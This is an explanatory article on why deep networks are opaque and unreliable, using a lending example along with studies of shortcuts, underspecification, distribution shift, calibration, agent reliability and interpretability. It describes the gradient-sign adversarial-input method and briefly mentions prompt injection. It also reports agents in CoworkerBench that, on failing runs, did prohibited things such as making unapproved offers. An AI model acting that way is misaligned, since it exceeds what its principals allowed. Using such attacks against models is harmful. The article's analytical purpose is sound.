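# Why deep networks are hard to trust and hard to explain, and when to prefer explainable models

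## What does it mean to call a deep network opaque or unreliable?

A deep network is a computer model made of many layers of simple numerical units. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, which a computer adjusts by working through data. Deep networks recognise faces, transcribe speech, write text and read medical scans, and on many such tasks they beat every older method. People complain that deep networks are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output, hence the nickname "black box". People also complain that they are unreliable, meaning that they do well in testing and then worse, sometimes much worse, in real use.

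Opacity and unreliability are separate problems. A pocket calculator is almost never wrong, though it is opaque to nearly everyone who owns one, and a rule short enough to fit on an index card can be useless even if it is clear. The two problems tend to come up together because opacity makes unreliability harder to catch. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guide to managing AI risk, says roughly that a transparent system need not be accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

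### How a network is trained and tested

Most machine learning, deep or not, starts from labelled examples. For example, a lender might have records of 100,000 past loans, each with facts about the borrower at the time of the application and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The facts enter the network as a row of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the results to get a total z, and applies a simple function to z, often f(z) = max(0, z), which turns any negative total into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces a number that the lender can read as the chance of default.

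Without that small function, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review for *Nature* that a network of 5 to 20 layers that use it can respond to the tiny details that separate a white wolf from a Samoyed (a white, wolf-like dog) while ignoring large differences in pose, lighting and background.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the outputs worthless. Training repeats one step many times. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the error E, the gap between the outputs and the right answers. It then works out, for each weight w, how much E would rise or fall if w rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

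w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The process stops when the average error stops falling. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs, and wrote in 2015 that a typical system could have up to hundreds of millions of them. The adjustment of the weights, rather than a person, determines what the units in the middle layers detect. An engineer can explain why a network has twenty layers, but not why a particular weight ended up at −0.32.

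A big enough network can memorise its training examples, so low error on them proves little. The lender therefore holds back 10,000 of its loans, trains the network on the other 90,000, and measures accuracy on the ones it held back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. If the network gets 95% of the held-out loans right, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so its true accuracy on loans of this kind very probably lies between 94.5% and 95.5%. The lender can calculate this range without understanding how the network works.

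The calculation does assume that future loans come from the same source as the held-out ones. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) call it "not a realistic assumption in the real world" and write that the performance of the best systems tends to drop between the lab and the field. The lender's loans can change when a recession arrives or a new branch opens in a university town. Borrowers also react to the scoring. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that people can improve their credit rating by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay. And the lender only learns whether someone repays if it lent to them. People it turned away are missing from both the training loans and the held-out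 loans, so the 95% doesn't cover them.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of Hardt's book, models' accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but their ranking does, to a surprising degree. If that is right, a held-out test is poor evidence of how accurate a network will be elsewhere but decent evidence that it will still beat the models it beat in that test. The summary's evidence on rankings centres on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it would be rash to assume that rankings carry over in the same way for loan data.

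### One lender, three models, one refusal

Suppose the lender has narrowed its choice to three models. The simplest is a points scorecard, here with invented numbers and a pass mark of 60:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Late payments in the past two years | none 40, one 25, two or more 5 |
| Share of available credit in use | under 30% 35, 30–50% 20, over 50% 5 |
| Average age of accounts | 8 years or more 25, 3 to 8 years 15, under 3 years 5 |

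Real scorecards have more rows but a similar structure. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, trains its credit models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Lipton notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for this choice in a technical report.

The next candidate is an ensemble of 500 boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in a number. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. The last candidate is a deep network with ten million weights. It uses the applicant's month-by-month transaction history as well as the facts on the scorecard.

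Suppose an applicant has one late payment, uses 45% of her available credit, and has accounts that are two years old on average. The scorecard gives her 25 + 20 + 5 = 50 points, ten short of the 60 she needs. The trees and the network would refuse her too. If the lender uses the scorecard, a loan officer can show her the sum and tell her that she would have had 65 points with no late payment, or that she would reach 60 if she waited a year for her accounts to age. If the lender uses the trees or the network, the officer has only a predicted chance of default, such as 14% against a limit of 10%, and no comparable sum to show her.

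### Opaque to whom, and why?

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three forms of opacity that can keep people from finding out how a model reached its answer in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state doesn't disclose the procedure. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people could not read the code if they had it. The third comes from machine learning at scale, which optimises over so many dimensions that the result doesn't fit the way people reason.

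Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. A lender that keeps its scorecard secret makes a very simple model opaque, but it can fix this by publishing the scorecard. An applicant who can't read the published formula can take it to someone who can. With the deep network, the lender could publish all ten million weights and hire any expert it liked, and the applicant would still have no explanation for her refusal. People usually mean this opacity of scale when they call a deep network a black box.

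A person could follow every step of the network's calculation, since each is a multiplication, an addition or a comparison with zero. Working through one weight per second without sleeping, they would finish the applicant's case in about 116 days, with the same 14% and no better idea where it came from. It is therefore unclear what would count as understanding the calculation. Lipton complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without defining the term, and proposed several meanings to choose from.

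The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. The scorecard meets this standard. Decomposability is weaker and requires only that each input, weight and branch of a tree make sense by itself. The boosted trees do fairly well on decomposability but badly on simulatability, because a person can read one tree but can't hold 500 in mind. The network does badly on both. Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will settle on a single best solution. Logistic regression has this property, but deep learning did not, at least when Lipton wrote.

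Post-hoc explanation is quite different from all of these. It is an account of an output that a second method produces after the model is finished, such as a sentence of text, a heat map over an image, or a list of similar past cases. A post-hoc explanation can be useful without revealing how the model works, and it can also be plausible but false. Each one therefore needs to be checked for faithfulness, meaning that it matches what the model actually computed. Lipton remarks that if people count as interpretable, it is only in this post-hoc sense, since the process of making a decision may well be distinct from the process of explaining it.

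No family of models is therefore inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree may also be far too big to understand as a whole, yet an applicant can still check her own refusal if her path through it is only a dozen questions long. Even the parts of a model that are easy to read can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight on a line of the scorecard could change sign in the same way.

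A decade later, the terminology is not much clearer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's three levels of transparency. The paper caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them. NIST uses the terms differently. In its usage, explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns what the output means to the person using it. In what follows, an interpretable model is one whose whole calculation people can follow.

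### Reliability and some neighbouring terms

Lipton observes that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. People ask for more than accuracy when they suspect that the test score doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model.

A model is reliable if it performs as expected for the people, places and times it is actually used for. The engineering standard that NIST quotes defines reliability as holding for a given period and under given conditions, so a scorecard that was reliable in 2019 may not be reliable now.

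A network is robust if its output stays correct when its input is disturbed, whether by accident (a mistyped income) or on purpose (an applicant who has worked out which figure to adjust). NIST uses the word more broadly to mean that a system works well in a variety of circumstances, including uses nobody planned.

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives each of a thousand borrowers a 14% chance of default, about 140 should default. A model can rank borrowers perfectly by risk and still be badly calibrated, which matters to a lender that rejects anyone with a predicted chance of default above 10%.

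Privacy in a model mostly concerns what outsiders can learn from it about particular people. The lender's training records contain real people's debts and missed payments, and someone who studies the model's behaviour may be able to infer things about those people.

A lender would like all of these and an explanation for the applicant. NIST warns that they can conflict, and that an organisation may have to trade interpretability against privacy or accuracy. It adds that measuring a trade-off doesn't settle how to resolve it, because that depends on what the people involved value.

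### Where explainable AI came from

People wanted machines to explain their answers before deep learning existed. Early AI systems worked by logical inference on symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. But Gunning and Aha (2019) say in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings often wasn't a sufficient explanation for its users, and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. Machine learning replaced these systems because it worked better, but this meant losing the readable traces.

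DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the modern field its name and much of its early funding. It planned a programme on explainable AI, or XAI, in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because an explanation that makes people trust a bad model does harm.

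The same document assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha drew this as a chart labelled "notional", meaning that it illustrates the assumption and doesn't plot measurements. Whether the assumption is true is an empirical question, and a wrong answer could cost the lender money.

The other push came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and which restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, such as loan refusals. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, claimed that the law would in effect let anyone demand an explanation of such a decision, and questioned whether the weights of a multilayer network could be explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt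 and Floridi (2017), in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, replied that the regulation promises only a "right to be informed" about the general logic of a system, not the reasons for a specific decision. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that the regulation's text entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that this is a right to explanation whatever one calls it. The dispute gave computer scientists a practical reason to care about what the law requires a lender to tell a refused applicant.

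A lender worried about opaque models has three broad options. It can build an interpretable model and use it to make decisions. It can use an opaque model and explain each output afterwards with a second method. Or it can leave the model unexplained and rely on evidence of how well it performs in tests and in use.

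## Why do networks that pass their tests fail in use?

Training lowers the average error on the training examples, and a held-out test measures the average error on other examples from the same source. Neither checks whether a right answer came from a sensible rule. So a network can learn a rule that works on a lender's old loans, pass a test on old loans it hasn't seen, and still fail on next year's loans.

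### Shortcuts

Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, and the ink shows up in photographs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019), which found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on these marks. The marks are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. Nothing in training discourages the network from relying on them. The doctor may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carries extra information, and a network that ignored it would do worse on the held-out test. But in use, the network should help the doctor decide whether a lesion is cancerous, and there may be no ink yet.

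Chest drains cause the same problem in X-rays. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain to let the air out. A network that learns to spot drains will find many patients with the condition, but they are the ones a doctor has already diagnosed. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested how severe this problem can be. They took X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford, and used a separate network to sort them by whether a drain was visible. They built a training set in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the other patients didn't. In half of the 100 test images, the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and in the other half it didn't.

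The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The network got 0.995 on the images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and 0.23 on the others. The 0.23 means that the network usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain.

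Ordinary training should produce this result. If half the patients in the training set have a pneumothorax, a drain by itself raises the chance to 75% and the absence of one lowers it to 25%. A network that minimises average error will build those probabilities into its scores. Kina and Petersen removed this effect by recalibrating the scores separately for images with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. The AUROC rose to 0.73 on the disagreeing images and fell to 0.73 on the agreeing ones, where the drain no longer helped. So the network had also learned something about lungs, but the drain had outweighed it. The fix only works if someone knows which X-rays show a drain, and the figures are rough because the test used 100 images.

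Removing a shortcut is fairly easy once somebody has identified it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on X-rays chosen so that 95% fitted a pattern linking the diagnosis to the patient's sex. The baseline network's AUROC was 0.79 on the ordinary test images, but 0.46 on a set where the pattern was reversed. Showing the network the rare combinations more often during training raised its AUROC on the reversed set to 0.84. More elaborate methods train the network to keep information about sex separate from information about the diagnosis. The best of these reached 0.85, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs, and two of them barely helped on their own. But all of these approaches require training images labelled for the shortcut, and people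 won't add those labels for a cue they haven't thought of.

### Underspecification

Networks don't always come to rely on a shortcut, even a perfect one. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with one coloured pixel in the corner that always gave away the answer. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to accuracy on images with it for a good while before the two separated. In some runs they separated early, and in others no lasting gap appeared. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

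D'Amour and colleagues call the general problem underspecification. One training procedure can return many models that do equally well on the held-out test but behave differently elsewhere (a collection of near-equal models is also called a Rashomon set). Their test scores don't distinguish them, so which one the lender gets is a matter of luck.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no network involved. In the model, β is the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and this rate is all that can be learned from early case counts. An invented disease with β = 1.25 and D = 1 and another with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both grow at 0.25 a day, so their early curves look the same. But the first peaks with about 2% of the population infected at once, and the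 second with about 36%. A program that fits the early data will return one answer or the other depending on where it starts its search.

Deep networks have this problem on a far larger scale. They often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and training stops at whichever one it happens to reach.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, with the copies differing only in their random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all of them on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially damaged versions of the same photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard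 deviation in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11 points) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's average accuracy fell from 75.9% on ordinary photographs to 19.7% on pixelated ones, but this only shows that pixelated images are harder for every copy. The evidence of underspecification is the spread in the copies' scores. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the standard deviation was about twenty times as large. A copy two standard deviations above the average would get about 24.5% of the pixelated images right, and one two below would get about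 15%. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its scores on damaged images, since the correlations were weak and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

BiT did far better than ResNet-50 on the damaged images, but its copies still varied. On the contrast test, their spread was more than twice that of ResNet-50's copies. It might have been wider still if the 30 copies hadn't all shared the same earlier training. Both networks are old, so the exact figures aren't a guide to current ones, but they show that a bigger network trained on more data can be much more accurate while its behaviour on unfamiliar images still depends partly on chance.

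D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network meant for clinics, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the final training stage, then tested them on images from a type of camera that the training data didn't include. The copies' AUROC varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so the usual test would have given a clinic no reason to prefer either.

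Chance can also determine how heavily a model relies on a shortcut. The same researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All got between 96.0% and 96.5% right, but some linked pronouns to professions by gender much more strongly than others. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

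### Distribution shift

A network's average accuracy tends to drop when the data change. Training fits the weights to the training data and doesn't directly constrain how the network handles other data. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the drop for chest X-rays in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on CheXpert and ran them unchanged on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a different hospital system. For pneumothorax, ResNet's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 and DenseNet's from 0.935 to 0.810. For pleural effusion, both fell by between 0.07 and 0.08.

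The figures from the home hospital are probably a bit too high, because they come from only 202 images, which Zhang and colleagues had also used to pick the best version of each network. Some of the drop may also come from differences in how the two datasets label X-rays. The drop caused by moving hospitals could therefore be smaller than the reported 7 to 13 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

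Zhang and colleagues stress that DenseNet did better than the other network on pneumothorax in test data from the same source as its training data, but worse in data from elsewhere. The margins of error overlap heavily in both cases, so the two networks may be about equally good, and the reversal is only weak evidence against Hardt's finding that rankings carry over between datasets.

They attribute DenseNet's larger drop to a shortcut it learned from the training hospital's data. They drew heat maps of the parts of each image that most affected the output. The upper right lung stood out in 15 of 18 confident and correct diagnoses of pneumothorax, and in all eight confident false alarms. They argue that an unusually large share of the pneumothorax cases in CheXpert arise from medical procedures, such as inserting a catheter on the right side. If they are right, DenseNet had partly learned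 where the condition tends to occur at one hospital. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on 26 images and on heat maps, which are themselves uncertain evidence.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, lists such attacks alongside a newer one, prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to carry out an unauthorised task.

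The attacker can use the same calculus that training uses to lower the error E. An attacker who has a copy of the network can leave the weights alone, work out how E changes with each input x, and move the inputs to raise it:

x ← x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x)

Here ε is a small number that caps the change to each input. Changes too small to notice can alter a network's output because the network adds up so many inputs. Suppose a unit sums 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.02 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by about 0.02. Natural photographs almost never contain such a coordinated change, so ordinary training and held-out tests do little to guard against one. Developers can train a network on altered inputs as well,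 which helps but has drawbacks.

D'Amour and colleagues derived a related result for a simplified network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. Two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary data. But for either one, an attacker can find a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. A network's weak spot therefore depends on its random weights. Real networks are much more complicated, so this result explains how such weaknesses can arise but not how common they are.

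### Misplaced confidence

A failing network would do less harm if its confidence dropped at the same time. Often it doesn't, partly because the scores depend on how common each answer was in the training data. Suppose 10% of the lender's past borrowers defaulted, and the network gives an applicant a 14% chance of default. Then a recession raises the overall default rate to 20%. If nothing else about borrowers changes, the right figure for this applicant comes from a standard formula, which Kina and Petersen also use:

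r′ = (π′/π) · r / [(π′/π) · r + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) · (1 − r)]

Here r is the old score, π is the old default rate and π′ is the new one. With r = 0.14, π = 0.10 and π′ = 0.20, the applicant's chance of default is about 27%, but the network will keep giving 14% until someone corrects it.

Training can also make a network overconfident. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. This error keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training can keep raising p even after the network gets every training example right.

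Developers often correct a network's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score z by a constant T before turning it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). They pick T so that the probabilities fit the outcomes on held-out data. The network becomes more confident if T is below 1 and less confident if it is above 1. Zhang and colleagues found that their X-ray networks were slightly underconfident on CheXpert, so they set T between about 0.75 and 0.82 and then ran the adjusted networks on MIMIC-CXR. Calibration on MIMIC-CXR was no better overall, and average confidence in wrong answers rose for both networks and both conditions, for example from 72% to 76% for ResNet on pleural effusion.

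Any temperature T below 1 raises the network's confidence in every answer, right or wrong, so the rise that the paper presents as a consistent pattern is just arithmetic. The more useful finding is that an adjustment that suited the first hospital brought no benefit at the second. A hospital that buys an X-ray network therefore can't assume that the seller's calibration will hold for its own patients.

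### Language models that succeed only some of the time

An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it gets the same image, but language models usually pick their words partly at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that some variation remains even without this randomness, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the changing load on servers. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching or editing files, so one different word early on can lead to a different course of action. An average success rate doesn't show whether a model always succeeds on most tasks or sometimes succeeds on all of them.

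The gap shows up even on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right, four for each variant, in 85.8% of families.

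That is better than it may look, because a model that got each answer right 97% of the time independently would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the failures cluster on particular prompts, mostly ones that involve pictures. Vision accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model on a test panel had failed, so the prompts aren't a fair sample of easy tasks. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original prompts right.

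The gap is wider for agents doing office work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated organisation, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. In half of the 32 tasks it solved on some runs but not others, a failing run did something the task prohibited, such as making an offer that nobody had approved.

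The model most likely to solve a task at least once in several tries may not be the one most likely to solve it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times per model. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of them at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single tries, with 58.3%, but second at succeeding every time, with 46.9%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) shows a similar split on programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks than GPT-6 Astra at least once in five runs (47 against 36), but fewer on all five runs (9 against 15). Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best would want the model more likely to succeed at least once, while someone who has to act on a single attempt would want the more consistent one.

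Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only a little more reliable overall. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, running each task five times and also rewording the instructions. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they still gave inconsistent results, and some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded.

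Their consistency score is the same for an agent that always fails a task as for one that always succeeds. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so both agents get 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model that improves from always failing to usually succeeding can therefore get a lower consistency score. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest instead that larger models have more ways of solving a task. The counts of tasks solved every time don't have this problem, and they still show a large gap in the models of late 2026.

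### Simple models fail too

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. To detect it early, hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, that gives each patient a sepsis score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. By those figures, only about one in eight patients flagged had sepsis.

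This model was a penalised logistic regression, not a deep network, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). FICO uses the same kind of model, but without the penalty, which keeps the weights small. The model was opaque to the hospitals only because Epic kept it secret.

Epic also had plenty of data, and developed and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But antibiotics were among the model's inputs, and doctors order them when they already suspect an infection, so the model had a shortcut much like the ink around a skin lesion. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's figures weren't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, as University of Michigan's *Popular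 sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports. Distribution shift also contributed to the model's failure. A later study found that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic's second version is harder to interpret but more accurate. It uses boosted decision trees, and Wong, Currey and colleagues measured its AUROC at 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The comparison doesn't show that trees beat regression, because Epic also fixed known design flaws and each site tuned the new model on its own past patients. The new version still behaves differently across hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert at a score of 14 and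 another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected.

Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so each model used a different set of variants to represent the same groups. The models performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. Performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated (the rank correlation was 0.135).

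A lender that picks the scorecard over the network still faces these problems, but it has a better chance of noticing them. The sepsis model could use only inputs that someone had listed, and anyone at Epic who read the list could have asked why it included antibiotics. The skin network took in pixels, some of them purple from ink, so the ink never appeared on a list of inputs that someone could question.

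## Why can nobody simply read how a deep network reaches its answer?

An engineer who suspects that the skin network relies on ink may look inside it and find no unit that detects ink, or find one that also responds to hair and shadows. Companies that build language models have the same difficulty, even though they have every weight and can record every intermediate value. The AI company Anthropic writes in the introduction to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it publishes research on the inner workings of models, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

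### Three concepts in two units

Suppose the lender's network has to keep track of three things in an applicant's transactions: gambling, payday loans and seasonal work. It has only two units for this, and their values can be negative. If each unit stood for one concept, the network would have to drop the third. Instead, it can give each concept its own combination of values:

| What the transactions show | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
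| --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | 1 | 0 |
| Payday loans | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Seasonal work | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Gambling and payday loans | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

A unit in the next layer can detect payday loans by computing max(0, −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2). The result is 1 for an applicant with only payday loans. For an applicant with only gambling or only seasonal work, the sum is −0.5, which the max function turns into 0. Similar sums detect the other two concepts, so the network detects all three correctly as long as no applicant has more than one.

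If an applicant's history shows both gambling and payday loans, the sums give each only half strength. If it shows all three concepts, the values cancel out, and the network is left with the same values as for someone with none. These mistakes matter little when the concepts are rare. If each appears in 1% of histories, independently of the others, only about 1% of the histories with at least one concept have more than one.

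Researchers call this superposition. Each concept is spread across several units, and each unit helps represent several concepts. Someone who studied only unit 1 would see it rise with gambling and fall with payday loans or seasonal work, a pattern that matches no concept people have a word for. A layer with thousands of units has room for a huge number of combinations that barely overlap, so a large network could store far more concepts than it has units.

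Researchers dispute how much real networks do this. A famous piece of evidence was a unit in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread such evidence, including an example Cammarata had helped find. Ordinary improvements to the design of an early image classifier raised the share of easily interpreted units in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. In Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of units have one main role (counting a unit's positive and negative activity separately). In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

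The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit and depends on the weakest response that counts and on what qualifies as a single job. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that single units in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Superposition may therefore be a smaller obstacle than most researchers believed, although Shone and Dunlap still find that models spread individual facts over many units.

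Even if every unit in a network had one clear job, the network's size alone would make it hard to follow. Qwen3-32B uses each of its weights about once for every word or part of a word that it writes, so a person working through one weight per second would need about a thousand years for each. Knowing what every unit does also wouldn't explain a particular answer, much as knowing what each employee of a large company does wouldn't explain why the company turned down a particular contract.

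### Taking a network apart

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. Researchers look for the concepts inside it, trace how some lead to others, and then change them to see whether the output changes. Better-known tools such as SHAP, LIME and heat maps mostly show which inputs mattered and leave out the steps between input and output.

One common way to find the concepts is to train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of values at one layer of the original network, known as an activation and written h, and turns it into a longer list f. Researchers call the entries of f features. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild h from them:

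f = max(0, W·h + b)

ĥ = V·f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the error in the rebuilt activation, and λ sets the penalty for using features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with only a few of them. In the toy case, h is a pair of numbers and f could have three entries. Almost every pair other than (0, 0) lies along one of three directions, so after training on enough applicants the autoencoder should end up with one feature for each direction. It doesn't name the features, so a person or another model has to look at the applicants who activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common.

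Such guesses can mislead, as a small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows. The researchers asked a language model for the colour of grass and used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find its features. Two features seemed to represent green, because both responded most strongly to text about green and made green-related words more likely. But suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

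The researchers then traced which later features each of the two was connected to. The one that had changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that pushes the model to write "green". The one that had no effect was connected to features for hex codes, which web designers use to specify colours. The researchers then asked the model for the hex code of green. This time, suppressing the feature that had no effect before changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

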